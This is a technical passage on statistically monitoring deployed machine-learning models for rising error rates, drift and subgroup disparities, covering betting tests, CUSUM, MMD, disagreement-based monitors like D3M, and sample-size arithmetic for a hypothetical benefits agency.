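A CUSUM chart limits how often false alarms occur. A different kind of test limits the chance that one will ever occur, however often the agency looks. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, present it as a running bet against the claim that the error rate is at most 5%. The bettor starts with a stake of £1, and after each case multiplies the stake by:

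1 + λ × (z − 0.05)

Here z is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ sets how much the bettor risks. The bettor may change λ between cases but must choose it before seeing the next one. With λ at about 1.05, each error doubles the stake and each correct decision reduces it by 5.3%. A month with 20 errors in 400 cases would turn £1 into about a tenth of a penny, while a month with 40 errors would turn it into almost £3,900.

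The agency raises an alarm when the stake has grown by a factor of 1/α, where α is the false alarm probability it is willing to accept. If α is 5%, it raises the alarm at £20. If the system's error rate really is 5%, the bet is fair, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1, and if the rate is lower, the bettor loses money on average. If 100 agencies each bet £1 against a system with an error rate of 5% and stop if they reach £20, they can't expect to have more than £100 between them at any point, because the bets are fair. So on average no more than five of them can reach £20, however long they continue. This result is *Ville's inequality* (1939), and *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses it in the same way to monitor a model's predicted probabilities.

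The bet is closely related to the CUSUM chart. The logarithms of 2 and 0.947 are 0.69 and −0.054, the same steps as before. An alarm at £20 corresponds to a score of 3, so if the error rate is already 10% when the bet begins, the alarm comes after about 150 cases. Unlike the chart, the bet has no floor. After six months at 5%, the stake would typically have shrunk to a tiny fraction of a penny, and if the error rate then doubled, the bettor would need about 2,100 more cases, or five months, to reach £20. The chart's floor is equivalent to giving the bettor a new £1 whenever the old stake falls below that. This lets the chart detect a change quickly, but enough new stakes will eventually produce a false alarm.

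Timans and colleagues reduce the problem by adjusting λ to the results so far. Their bettor risks nothing while the average error rate of past cases is below the limit, and risks more when it is clearly above. The bettor can also use only recent cases, which speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely. They show that detection still takes longer when the change comes late or is small.

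### How fast these tests are

Podkopaev and Ramdas use the same mathematics to compare a deployed model with its performance before launch. Their method calculates an upper limit for the error rate before launch and a lower limit for the rate since then, and raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the margin. The lower limit stays valid no matter how often anyone checks it, and the method still works when labels arrive late. Uncertainty about the error rate before launch makes the test more cautious. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 labelled cases from before launch, the upper limit was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate.

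They also wanted a test that ignores harmless changes. They trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones, with the test set to tolerate a rise of ten points in the error rate. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently cause an alarm, but moving them within the image did. People would hardly notice that the digits had moved, so someone guessing which distortion was dangerous might well have picked the wrong one.

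When the data may keep drifting, the method tracks the average error rate since launch, which can hide a late rise. Suppose the agency's system has an error rate of 5% for a year and 10% from then on. The average since launch takes eight months to reach 7%, and the agency would need still longer to be confident that it had. Timans and colleagues therefore test the current rate. In one experiment, they trained a model to recognise land use from 11 years of satellite images and monitored it on images from the next five. Their test raised an alarm sooner than the other methods that kept false alarms under control. Simply watching the running average gave earlier alarms, but too many were false.

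*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead bets on how unusual each new prediction error is compared with earlier ones. It also adjusts to mild covariate shift so that such shifts don't cause alarms. The table shows how many cases WATCH and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas each needed to detect harmful concept drift, as rounded averages over 200 runs.

| Data | WATCH, 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same guarantee | WATCH, 20,000 cases to a false alarm on average | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same guarantee |
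|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 120 | 540 | 100 | 110 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 600 | 160 | 150 |
| Superconductors | 170 | 800 | 140 | 190 |

WATCH is more than three times as fast as the older method under the strict guarantee, but the two are fairly close under the weaker one, where the older method needs only about a quarter as many cases as it does under the strict one. The choice of guarantee can therefore matter more than the choice of method. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) suggests using the weaker guarantee where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one, which is probably true of most medical uses. The drawback of WATCH's speed is that an alarm shows only that the pattern of errors has changed, not that the error rate has passed a chosen limit.

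Labels are usually the bottleneck, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch them with prediction-powered inference, the method of combining a few expert labels with many from a second model. At each step, their monitor received one true label and 15 cases that only the second model had labelled. They compared it with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which used the true labels alone:

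| Task | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Answering increasingly hard questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The extra labels shortened the delay by 20% in one task and 12% in the other. The alarm still came long after the limit had been passed, even though Zhang and colleagues allowed a false alarm probability of up to 25%. It came earlier with a better second model. On the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model they tried and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

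### When the guarantee does not hold

Ville's inequality applies only if the bet really is unfavourable when nothing is wrong. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a betting monitor on forecasts of quantities such as traffic and electricity use. The monitor assumed that its data were *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. On artificial data that met this assumption, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data that nobody had tampered with, it raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs, whereas the guarantee would have allowed alarms in about seven.

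The real data may have contained some drift, so some of the alarms may have been correct. But Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data without drift, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The forecasting system continually corrected itself, so its errors depended on its earlier errors. Han and Qu recommend that anyone relying on such a guarantee first run the monitor on data known to be stable and count the alarms.

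The benefits agency is in a better position because its experts check a random sample. If they checked applications in order of arrival, 30 employees of one company with the same odd payslip might produce 30 errors in a row, and the stake would grow very large because of a single problem. A random sample of 400 from the month's 10,000 applications would include only one or two of them.

A correct alarm also does not always mean that the model needs replacing. Xu separately monitors how many borrowers repay early and how well the model's scores identify those borrowers. The monitor for the number of early repayments passed its alarm level of 20 in January 2018, both for a model that Xu retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The main test of the scores never raised an alarm between 2016 and 2025. These results suggest that the lender should adjust the overall level of its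 predictions before considering a new model. A more sensitive test did find that the unchanged model's scores had become less informative by April 2018, but that test guarantees only that a false alarm will take at least 20 months to occur on average.

### Fifty monitors at once

The agency may want to track each combination of ten offices and five benefit types, which would take 50 monitors. If each monitor has a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the agency should expect up to two or three false alarms even if performance is stable in all 50 combinations. Timans and colleagues' guarantee covers each monitor over time, but not the whole set.

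The chest X-ray study has this problem. Luis and colleagues ran charts for every finding, for both products and in both directions, without correcting for the number of charts. Four charts signalled a change. The team acknowledges that some of these signals may be due to chance. Because each chart has a 5% false alarm rate, a hospital would have little reason to act on any one signal without checking further.

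The simplest correction is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the 50 monitors. Each monitor's stake must then reach £1,000 instead of £20 to raise an alarm, and detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% takes about 340 cases instead of 150. Since each monitor receives only a fraction of the audit sample, the extra 190 cases could take a long time to arrive.

Dolin and colleagues recommend controlling the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. An agency with 50 monitors may be able to live with a few false alarms if most alarms are real. One of the procedures they mention, e-BH, works with stakes like those above. To keep the false discovery rate at 5%, the agency ranks its 50 stakes from largest to smallest and looks for the longest list of monitors that meets the following condition:

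| Number of monitors on the list | Stake that each of them needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | £1,000 |
| 2 | £500 |
| 5 | £200 |
| 10 | £100 |

If five monitors have reached £250, all five raise an alarm, though none would have alone. This makes the procedure good at detecting a fault that affects several offices at once, such as a bad update. It helps little when only one office has a problem, because that office's monitor must still reach £1,000 to raise an alarm.

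*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) applies false discovery control to successive tests of a classifier's accuracy as new batches of data arrive. A new test starts only after the previous one has raised an alarm, and the evidence needed for each new alarm depends on how many came before it.

If the agency only wants to know whether something is wrong somewhere, it can average the 50 stakes and raise an alarm when the average reaches £20. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* points out that this average needs no further correction, even if the monitors influence each other.

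### Slow decline

Gradual changes are harder to detect than sudden ones. Suppose the agency's error rate rises by a quarter of a point every month, from 5% to 11% over two years, and the agency compares each month with the average of the previous three. The true difference is only half a point, well within a two-point margin. The comparison may never raise a justified alarm in those two years, because the error rate in the reference period rises too.

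Some betting tests have the same weakness even though nobody chose a moving reference. Podkopaev and Ramdas examined tests that check for any departure from the earlier data, a family that includes WATCH. In their simulations, these tests consistently detected only sharp changes, and they reacted in much the same way to slow drifts whether harmful or harmless. The evidence for a change can even shrink over time, because the new data have become the norm.

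With a fixed reference period, the agency's error rate would pass the margin after eight months, and a CUSUM chart would accumulate evidence from every month after that. Xu's mortgage study compares all later results with limits set from a fixed reference period, 2001 to 2003. Even a fixed reference may not be enough for small groups, because their data arrive too slowly. Dolin and colleagues list detecting gradual decline, especially within subgroups of patients, as an open problem.

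An agency also can't keep the same reference period forever. If the legislature rewrites the rules for a benefit, the old error rate may no longer be achievable, and a new version of the system needs a new baseline. But the standard can slip each time the agency resets the baseline. If every update adds 1.5 points to the error rate, each one passes a test with a two-point margin, and after four updates the error rate has gone from 5% to 11%. This is the best reason to also run Dolin and colleagues' other test, which sets a fixed maximum error rate. With a maximum of 8%, the third update would fail at 9.5%, regardless of the baseline.

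## Detecting change before the outcomes are known

A lender waiting for its loans to end and the invented benefits agency waiting for its experts already have every input and output. According to Naveed and colleagues, drift in this data commonly serves as a proxy for performance because labels are so often missing. Some methods test only whether the data has changed, while others try to estimate the error rate.

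### Comparing new applications with old ones

For a single number such as income, the agency can use the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*. For every possible income x, it calculates the share of applicants who earn x or less, once for the reference period and once for the current month. The test looks at the widest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 38% of applicants earned £1,000 or less in the reference period, 43% do now, and the gap is no wider at any other income, then the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D is 0.05. With 400 applications from each period, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when D exceeds about 0.096. With 10,000 from each, the threshold is only 0.019. Inputs are easy to collect, so the agency can easily end up with a sample so large that the test detects changes too small to matter. Dolin and colleagues recommend this test for moderate sample sizes,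 and the related Anderson-Darling test when changes in rare values matter most.

Testing one feature at a time can miss a change in how features relate to each other. Suppose applicants with low incomes used to have low savings and those with high incomes had high savings, but now the pattern is reversed. The overall distributions of income and savings could both stay the same, so neither test would detect the change.

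*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares whole applications. It needs a *kernel*, a formula that gives any two applications a similarity between 0 (nothing alike) and 1 (identical). The agency then averages the similarities over many pairs:

MMD² = average(old, old) + average(new, new) − 2 × average(old, new)

If nothing has changed, a new application resembles an old one as much as two old ones resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 and 0.58 within the two groups and 0.52 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.14. To test whether 0.14 could be due to chance, the agency pools all the applications, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the figure. If it does this 999 times and never gets a value as high as 0.14, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The kernel, which is the formula for similarity, has to suit the data,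 because one that rates all applications as nearly identical will find no differences.

The agency can also train a classifier on part of the data to tell old applications from new ones, then test it on the rest. If the two periods are alike, the classifier will do no better than chance on average. On 400 test cases, half from each period, chance alone would produce 217 or more correct answers only about 5% of the time, so 217 is enough for an alarm. This test can detect any difference the classifier can learn, but the data used for training can't be used for testing.

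Dolin and colleagues warn that all such tests can be weak when the data have many dimensions, as images do. They consider choosing the right test for such data an open problem.

### Working back from approvals to entitlement

If the agency is willing to assume label shift, it can learn more from the system's outputs. Entitled applicants then look the same as before, and so do the others, so the system should still approve 96.25% of entitled applicants and 10% of the rest, as it did at launch:

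approval rate = 0.9625 × share entitled + 0.10 × (1 − share entitled)

At launch, 80% of applicants were entitled and the system approved 79%. Suppose it now approves 70.4%. Solving the equation gives:

share entitled = (0.704 − 0.10) / (0.9625 − 0.10) ≈ 70%

The agency can then work out a new error rate without any new labels. Of the 7,000 applicants who are entitled, the system wrongly refuses about 262, and of the 3,000 who are not entitled, it wrongly approves 300. The error rate has risen from 5% to 5.6%.

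The same arithmetic corrects the verdicts of an imperfect judge. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, the 2018 paper with the pneumonia example, proposed it for label shift. With more than two possible answers, there is one equation for each answer, and the agency solves them together by inverting the *confusion matrix*, the table of how often the system gives each output for each correct answer. The method fails if the system can't distinguish the groups. If it approved 79% of both entitled and unentitled people, its approval rate would be 79% regardless of how many were entitled.

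The estimate could also be badly wrong. Suppose 80% of applicants are still entitled, but a large employer has redesigned its payslips and the system misreads them. It now refuses 1,160 entitled people instead of 300. The approval rate would again be 70.4%, but the true error rate would be 13.6%. The agency cannot tell from the approval rate alone which of these two explanations is correct.

### Using the model's own confidence

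Many systems give a probability with each answer. A system is *calibrated* if these probabilities are right on average, so that about 95 of every 100 answers with 95% confidence are correct. The expected number of correct answers is then the sum of the probabilities:

| Confidence | Decisions in March | Decisions in April |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 95% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 71% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
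| Expected correct decisions | 9,500 | 8,940 |

The estimated error rate rises from 5% to 10.6%. Another version of the method tolerates some miscalibration. If experts found that 95% of the March decisions were correct, the agency finds the confidence level that 95% of the March decisions exceeded. It then estimates April's accuracy as the share of April decisions above that level.

Both versions work only if the link between confidence and correctness still holds after the change, but a model can give high confidence to wrong predictions on cases unlike those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that monitoring without labels can guarantee a limit on false alarms only under assumptions about calibration.

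The agency could instead train a second model to predict the first one's errors, but this may be difficult. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two models that read chest X-rays. Their predictors explained only about 6% and 8% of the variation in error across images.

An organisation can also reproduce the change on old cases that already have labels. For example, a clinic whose eye-scanning system does worse on blurred images can calculate its new error rate from the old error rates and the new share of blurred images. But Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) stress in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the same change in the data can have different causes. Recorded incomes at the benefits agency might fall because applicants are poorer, or because a fault in the payroll feed has started to leave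 out bonuses. If applicants are poorer, the agency should give more weight to its old low-income cases. If the feed is faulty, it should delete the bonuses from its old records and see how many decisions become wrong. Using real datasets with simulated faults, Leest and colleagues found that treating the two causes separately generally gave better estimates.

### Models that agree on old data

Several models may perform equally well on old data but differ on kinds of cases that were rare in it. If nearly all past applicants were employees, two models could agree about employees but treat the self-employed very differently. When many self-employed people start to apply, the models will disagree more often. Whenever two models give conflicting answers, at least one is wrong, so growing disagreement is a sign that the deployed model may be making more mistakes.

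Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea. It works in three steps:

1. The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score.
2. On a batch of old cases that the network did not train on, the monitor draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers from these ranges. It records the largest share of answers in any one set that differ from the model's own. It repeats this for 1,000 random batches, which shows how much disagreement is normal.
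3. After launch, it calculates the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if the figure is among the top 10% of those from the old data.

Detectron, an earlier method, needs the original training data after launch because that is when it trains new models to disagree. D3M doesn't need that data once the system is in use, which helps hospitals that may not be allowed to keep patient records indefinitely.

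Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with seven other methods on three datasets where models were known to get worse. One contained heart patients from other hospitals. Another contained photographs that researchers had collected to resemble a standard image set, and the third contained tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. This is how often D3M and four of the others raised an alarm for a batch of 50 cases:

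| Method | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that tells old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Shift in the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The tests allowed a false alarm rate of 10%, so the classifier and MMD did no better on the photographs than an alarm that went off at random. The photographs looked much like the old ones, but models still made more mistakes on them. Both disagreement methods were much better at detecting this, but the classifier beat them on the heart patients.

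D3M needs a reasonable amount of data to detect changes reliably. With batches of ten, it detected 38% of the changes in data on heart patients, 40% in photographs and 89% in tissue slides. With batches of 200, it detected at least 99% in all three. Its results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart patients in batches of 50.

These figures probably overstate D3M's performance. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well those settings detected the deterioration, which a hospital could not do for a change that has not happened yet. They also counted only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on old data, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. A hospital could apply this filter, however, because it requires only old data.

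The researchers then tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicted death within 14 days. The model was trained on records from before 2018 and hardly got worse in the following years. D3M raised fewer unnecessary alarms over this period than the other methods. In a second test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gave it increasing numbers of patients over 85. Its performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the decline. This test was easy, because few hospitals would overlook such a change in their patients' ages.

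An idealised version of D3M also has a mathematical guarantee, but it assumes that the correct answer for a given input never changes. If the original model is not accurate enough, the alternative models may disagree so much on old data that their disagreement on new data does not stand out, and collecting more new data does not solve this.

### Two worlds that look the same

Every method needs an assumption of this kind. The benefits agency could receive the same 10,000 applications in April in either of two cases. In the first, the law is the same as in March, and the system gets 5% of the decisions wrong. In the second, every correct answer is reversed, so the system gets 95% wrong. Because the applications are the same, the system's decisions, its confidence and the disagreement between alternative models are the same in both cases.

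Any figure the agency calculates from this data will be the same in both worlds. If its monitor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in the first world, it also has a 5% chance of raising an alarm in the second, where nearly every decision is wrong. No estimate of the error rate can be accurate in both worlds. An estimate of 5% would be 90 points too low in the second, and even the safest guess, 50%, would be 45 points off in each.

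*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same argument in general terms and treats the limit as mathematical rather than as a weakness of current tools. If P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from X, even if P(Y | X) changes.

A few labels would settle the matter here. If experts checked ten decisions, they would find nearly all of them right in one world and nearly all wrong in the other. Without labels, each method has to assume that something stays fixed:

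| Method | What has to stay fixed | What would mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | How entitled and other applicants look to the system | A new payslip that the system misreads |
| Model's confidence | How often answers at each confidence level are correct | New cases about which the model is confidently wrong |
| Reproducing the change on old cases | The correct answer for each true set of facts | A higher income ceiling |
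| Disagreement between models | The correct answer for each input | A higher income ceiling |

Tests of the inputs can show that the data have changed without any such assumption, because they do not estimate an error rate. But *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that anyone who uses them to find concept drift has to assume that the inputs and the correct answers tend to change together. That is often reasonable, for instance in a recession, but less so when a legislature changes a rule overnight, though the agency should at least know about such a change from the news.

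Dolin and colleagues note that, in practice, verifying that the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same usually requires testing it against labels. Without labels, an agency can still judge how plausible it is that the relation has stayed the same. The anatomy of a broken rib is unlikely to change between March and April, but fraudsters may well change their tactics.

Fraud is especially difficult because criminals try to make the inputs look normal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attacks in which the pattern of fraud changes but the distribution of inputs, P(X), does not. For instance, criminals might copy the amounts and times of ordinary card payments. A bank that relied on input tests would see no drift while its losses grew, and it might not discover the fraud until customers read their statements.

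Some monitors reduce each case to a single score, so they also miss any change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. *Conformal Blindness* (Szabadváry, 2026) gives an example for betting tests that score how unusual each outcome is, given the input. If people in an invented city become taller and heavier, but their weights are still what one would expect for their heights, the scores do not change. The population can change enormously without causing an alarm, even though the monitor receives every outcome. This particular change would be harmless to a model that predicts weight from height, but the failure to detect it shows that the monitor is not a general test for change. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) splits any change into a part that a given score can detect and a part that it cannot. A score designed to detect one particular change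 can remove that blind spot, but leaves others.

### Drift that does no harm

Label-free monitors can also raise alarms about changes that don't affect the model's answers. Badea and colleagues created such changes deliberately. Their X-ray models first turn an image into 1,024 internal numbers, then combine these into 18 outputs by multiplying and adding. Some changes to the internal numbers cancel out in the second step. If an output were 2a − b, for example, adding 1 to a and 2 to b would leave it the same. With 1,024 numbers and only 18 outputs, a great many such changes are possible.

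They made six changes of this kind, which left every output the same apart from rounding. A monitor that applied MMD to a summary of the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while one that used five of the outputs never did. The first monitor correctly detected that the data had changed, but nobody using the model would have noticed any difference.

They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as making them brighter, blurring them or covering the centre. Across the two models, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. But the internal monitor's measurements predicted how much a model's probabilities would deteriorate no better than guessing the average deterioration every time. The average change in the model's probabilities predicted this with less than half the error of that guess.

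Whether hospitals should monitor outputs depends on what they mean by harm. Badea and colleagues also looked at the loss of AUC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. The average change in probabilities predicted this loss less accurately than guessing the average loss did, and the MMD of the internal numbers predicted it best. A hospital that uses the scores to decide whose scan to read first may therefore need a different monitor from one that reports the probabilities to doctors.

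The rankings of these monitors are tentative because the six deliberate changes were artificial and both models fell short of the quality standard that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. Two better models later gave the same result for changes that did not affect the outputs.

### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

COVID-19 gave researchers a large natural change to study. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken by a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, between 2016 and 2020. From March 2020, the X-rays showed a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. Radiologists could easily see both changes.

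Kore and colleagues monitored a model that looks for 14 kinds of finding. They used MMD to compare batches of 500 images from different months, combining a compressed version of each image with the model's outputs. This detected the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay, while the model's average AUC hardly changed.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. An agency that cares mainly about errors could instead read the same result as an example of a drift alarm going off while the model worked as well as before. Both readings depend on the labels. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the AUC did not measure whether the model recognised the new disease. A program had also extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such automatic labelling too. The average may also have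 hidden changes in the results for single findings, which changed more than the averages in their other experiments.

Kore and colleagues also tested which changes the monitor would detect by artificially altering the mix of patients in samples of 4,000 images. The monitor raised an alarm when they replaced 5% of a sample with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. Younger patients were rare in the data, which might explain the difference, but the pattern did not hold for other groups, and the researchers could not find the reason. A hospital therefore can't assume that a monitor that detects an influx of young patients would also detect an influx of old ones.

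Sample size made a large difference. The monitor detected an increase in the share of men only when it had 4,000 images and 40% of them had been replaced. With 500 images, it never detected the increase. A large hospital takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, by which time many of the labels might have arrived.

Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels. This seems to be their best use, because a false alarm then leads only to an extra audit. A drift alarm can also show that an existing audit has become unrepresentative. In an example adapted from theirs, a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month because 90% of its patients are men. If the system is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the audit gives an error rate of 9.2%. If women later make up 90% of patients, an audit with the same quotas will still give 9.2%,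 but the true rate will be 18.8%. A fresh random sample each month avoids this problem.

An agency that orders an audit only after a drift alarm will never look for errors that occur without visible drift, so it still needs some regular checks, even if they are small.

### Scanners, outliers and agreement

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, reports that a change in the type of X-ray machine doubled the rate at which the AI recalled women for further tests. The researchers had tuned the system on data eight years older than the data in the live test. A clinic could detect such a jump in recalls by counting them, without labels or a complicated statistical test. But it would have to wait for the results of the further tests to know how many of the extra recalls were unnecessary.

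In the federated monitoring study FAMOS, Luis and colleagues charted the outputs of two commercial X-ray systems and also monitored the images. The study was a simulation with past X-rays from two British hospital trusts, and some of the team work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. At one trust, the platform summarised each of 898 images in 27 numbers and flagged the 78 that were unusually far from the average. About 90% of these had quality problems, most often a badly positioned patient.

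This could help a hospital find images it should retake. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the method sets its limit from the same images and will flag a little under 10% of almost any collection. To show whether image quality was getting worse, the team would need to compare the images with those from a fixed reference period. The team also could not check the images or outputs at the second trust, because the platform had deleted the data after 30 days.

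FAMOS had no correct answers for the X-rays, so it also tracked how often human readers accepted the AI's findings. Four readers at each trust judged 180 X-rays each over three months. At one trust, agreement stayed about the same. At the other, the fitted rate rose from about 70% to a little over 80%. As with a fall in overrides, this could mean that the readers had learned when the AI was reliable or that they had stopped checking it carefully (*automation bias*). Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which from their data. To find out, somebody would have to establish the correct reading of each X-ray and check whether the readers had started to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

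## Measuring disparities between groups

Suppose the error rate for minority-language speakers at the invented benefits agency rises from 5% to 20%. Only 200 of the 10,000 monthly applicants belong to this group, so the agency makes 40 mistakes a month about them instead of 10, and its overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.3%. A conventional test would need about 42,000 labelled applications to detect the rise in the overall rate, but only about 30 from the group to detect the rise in the group's own rate.

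Naveed and colleagues mention a similar failure in recommendation systems, whose accuracy can stay the same while outcomes for a protected group get worse. Regulators increasingly want separate figures for each group. In *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, Ardic and Dinc (2026) find that rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain all point towards monitoring heart devices by subgroup once they are in use.

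### What to compare

An agency that wants to treat two groups equally could compare any of these:

- **Selection rate:** the share of each group that the system approves.
- **False negative rate:** the share of entitled people whom it refuses.
- **False positive rate:** the share of people without entitlement whom it approves.
- **Calibration:** whether a score means the same in both groups. If 70% of majority applicants with a score of 0.7 are entitled, 70% of minority applicants with that score should be too. For plain approvals and refusals, the nearest equivalent is to compare how many approvals are right and how many refusals are wrong.

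The agency generally can't make all of these equal if the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people who are entitled. Suppose 80% of majority applicants are entitled but only 50% of minority applicants are. The table compares the majority's results with three ways of treating the minority, each of which makes the groups equal in one respect:

| | Majority | Minority, same error rates | Minority, equally reliable decisions | Minority, same approval rate |
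|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 80% | 57.5% | 40% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 5% | 5% | 24% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 4% | 60% |
| Approvals that are right | 95% | 83% | 95% | 62.5% |
| Refusals that are wrong | 20% | 6% | 20% | 0% |

If the error rates are the same for both groups, a refusal is over three times as likely to be wrong for a majority applicant as for a minority applicant. If decisions are equally reliable for both groups, the system refuses entitled minority applicants almost five times as often as entitled majority applicants. To approve 80% of each group, the system has to approve at least 300 of every 500 minority applicants who are not entitled.

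A better model can reduce these conflicts, but only a perfect one could remove the conflict between error rates and reliability, and even its approval rates would differ. The reason is that the measures depend on each other:

false positive rate = (entitled / not entitled) × (wrong approvals / right approvals) × (1 − false negative rate)

The first factor is 4 for the majority and 1 for the minority. If the other two factors are the same for both groups, the majority's false positive rate must be four times the minority's.

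The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this equation in 2017, after a dispute about COMPAS, a system that predicts re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The company that developed COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

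Choosing what to monitor is therefore a value judgement about which mistakes matter most. For a benefits agency, the false negative rate is probably the best choice, since a wrong refusal may leave a family unable to pay its rent. A doctor who reads a risk score needs a given score to mean the same level of risk for every patient. Selection rates are the easiest to monitor because they require no labels, but they can't show whether a group has a low approval rate because of mistakes or because fewer of its members are entitled. Comparisons that use labels won't help if the labels are biased, as they were for the algorithm that predicted the cost of care instead of illness.

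### How many cases a small group needs

Suppose the agency suspects that its error rate is 8% for minority-language speakers, compared with 5% for everyone else. It has so much more data about the other applicants that it can treat the 5% as known. If it uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it needs this many labelled cases from the group:

((1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / (0.08 − 0.05))² ≈ 480

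A monthly audit of 400 random applications includes about eight from this group, so 480 cases would take five years. By then, the supplier may have replaced the model several times. Experts could instead label all 200 of the group's applications each month, which would take them 100 hours, and have enough in under three months. The time depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Group's true error rate | Labelled cases needed | If experts label all 200 a month | If they audit 400 random applications a month |
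|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | Under a week | 4 months |
| 10% | 185 | 4 weeks | 2 years |
| 8% | 480 | Under 3 months | 5 years |
| 6% | 3,900 | 20 months | 41 years |

An ordinary audit will therefore detect a very large disparity in a small group fairly soon, but will practically never detect a moderate one. Disparities in false positive rates take even longer to detect, because these rates depend only on applicants who are not entitled. If those applicants make up a fifth of the group, collecting a sample of them takes five times as long as collecting a sample of the same size from the whole group.

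### Making small samples go further

The easiest remedy is to *oversample* the group. If 100 of the 400 audited applications come from minority-language speakers, the agency will have its 480 cases in under five months. It then has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate, and the margin of error for that rate grows only from 2.1 percentage points to 2.4. But the agency has to know who belongs to the group before it draws the sample, and it can't oversample dozens of groups at once.

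Agencies that use the same system could also pool their labels. Five agencies with eight cases a month each would collect 480 in a year. Pooling assumes that the system performs about equally well at all of them. If the group's error rate is 5% at four agencies and 20% at the fifth, the pooled rate is 8%, which suggests a moderate problem everywhere even though one agency has a severe problem and the others have none.

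A *hierarchical model* is a compromise between pooling the data from all groups and analysing each group separately. It moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, and moves it further when the group has little data. In a simple version, the agency adds 100 imaginary cases, including five errors, to every group. A group with two errors in eight real cases then gets an estimate of 7 out of 108, or 6.5%, instead of 25%. A group with 40 errors in 200 real cases gets 45 out of 300, or 15%, instead of 20%.

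This prevents many false alarms, because two errors in eight cases are weak evidence. But it assumes that groups resemble each other, so it understates the error rate of a small group whose rate really is higher. The agency could compensate by collecting more labels when a small group's estimate is moderately high.

A sequential test lets the agency check after every case and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the bet described earlier, where each error doubles the stake, the alarm comes after about 30 cases if the group's error rate is 20%, 150 if it is 10% and 525 if it is 8%. These numbers are close to those in the table, but the agency no longer has to guess the size of the disparity in advance.

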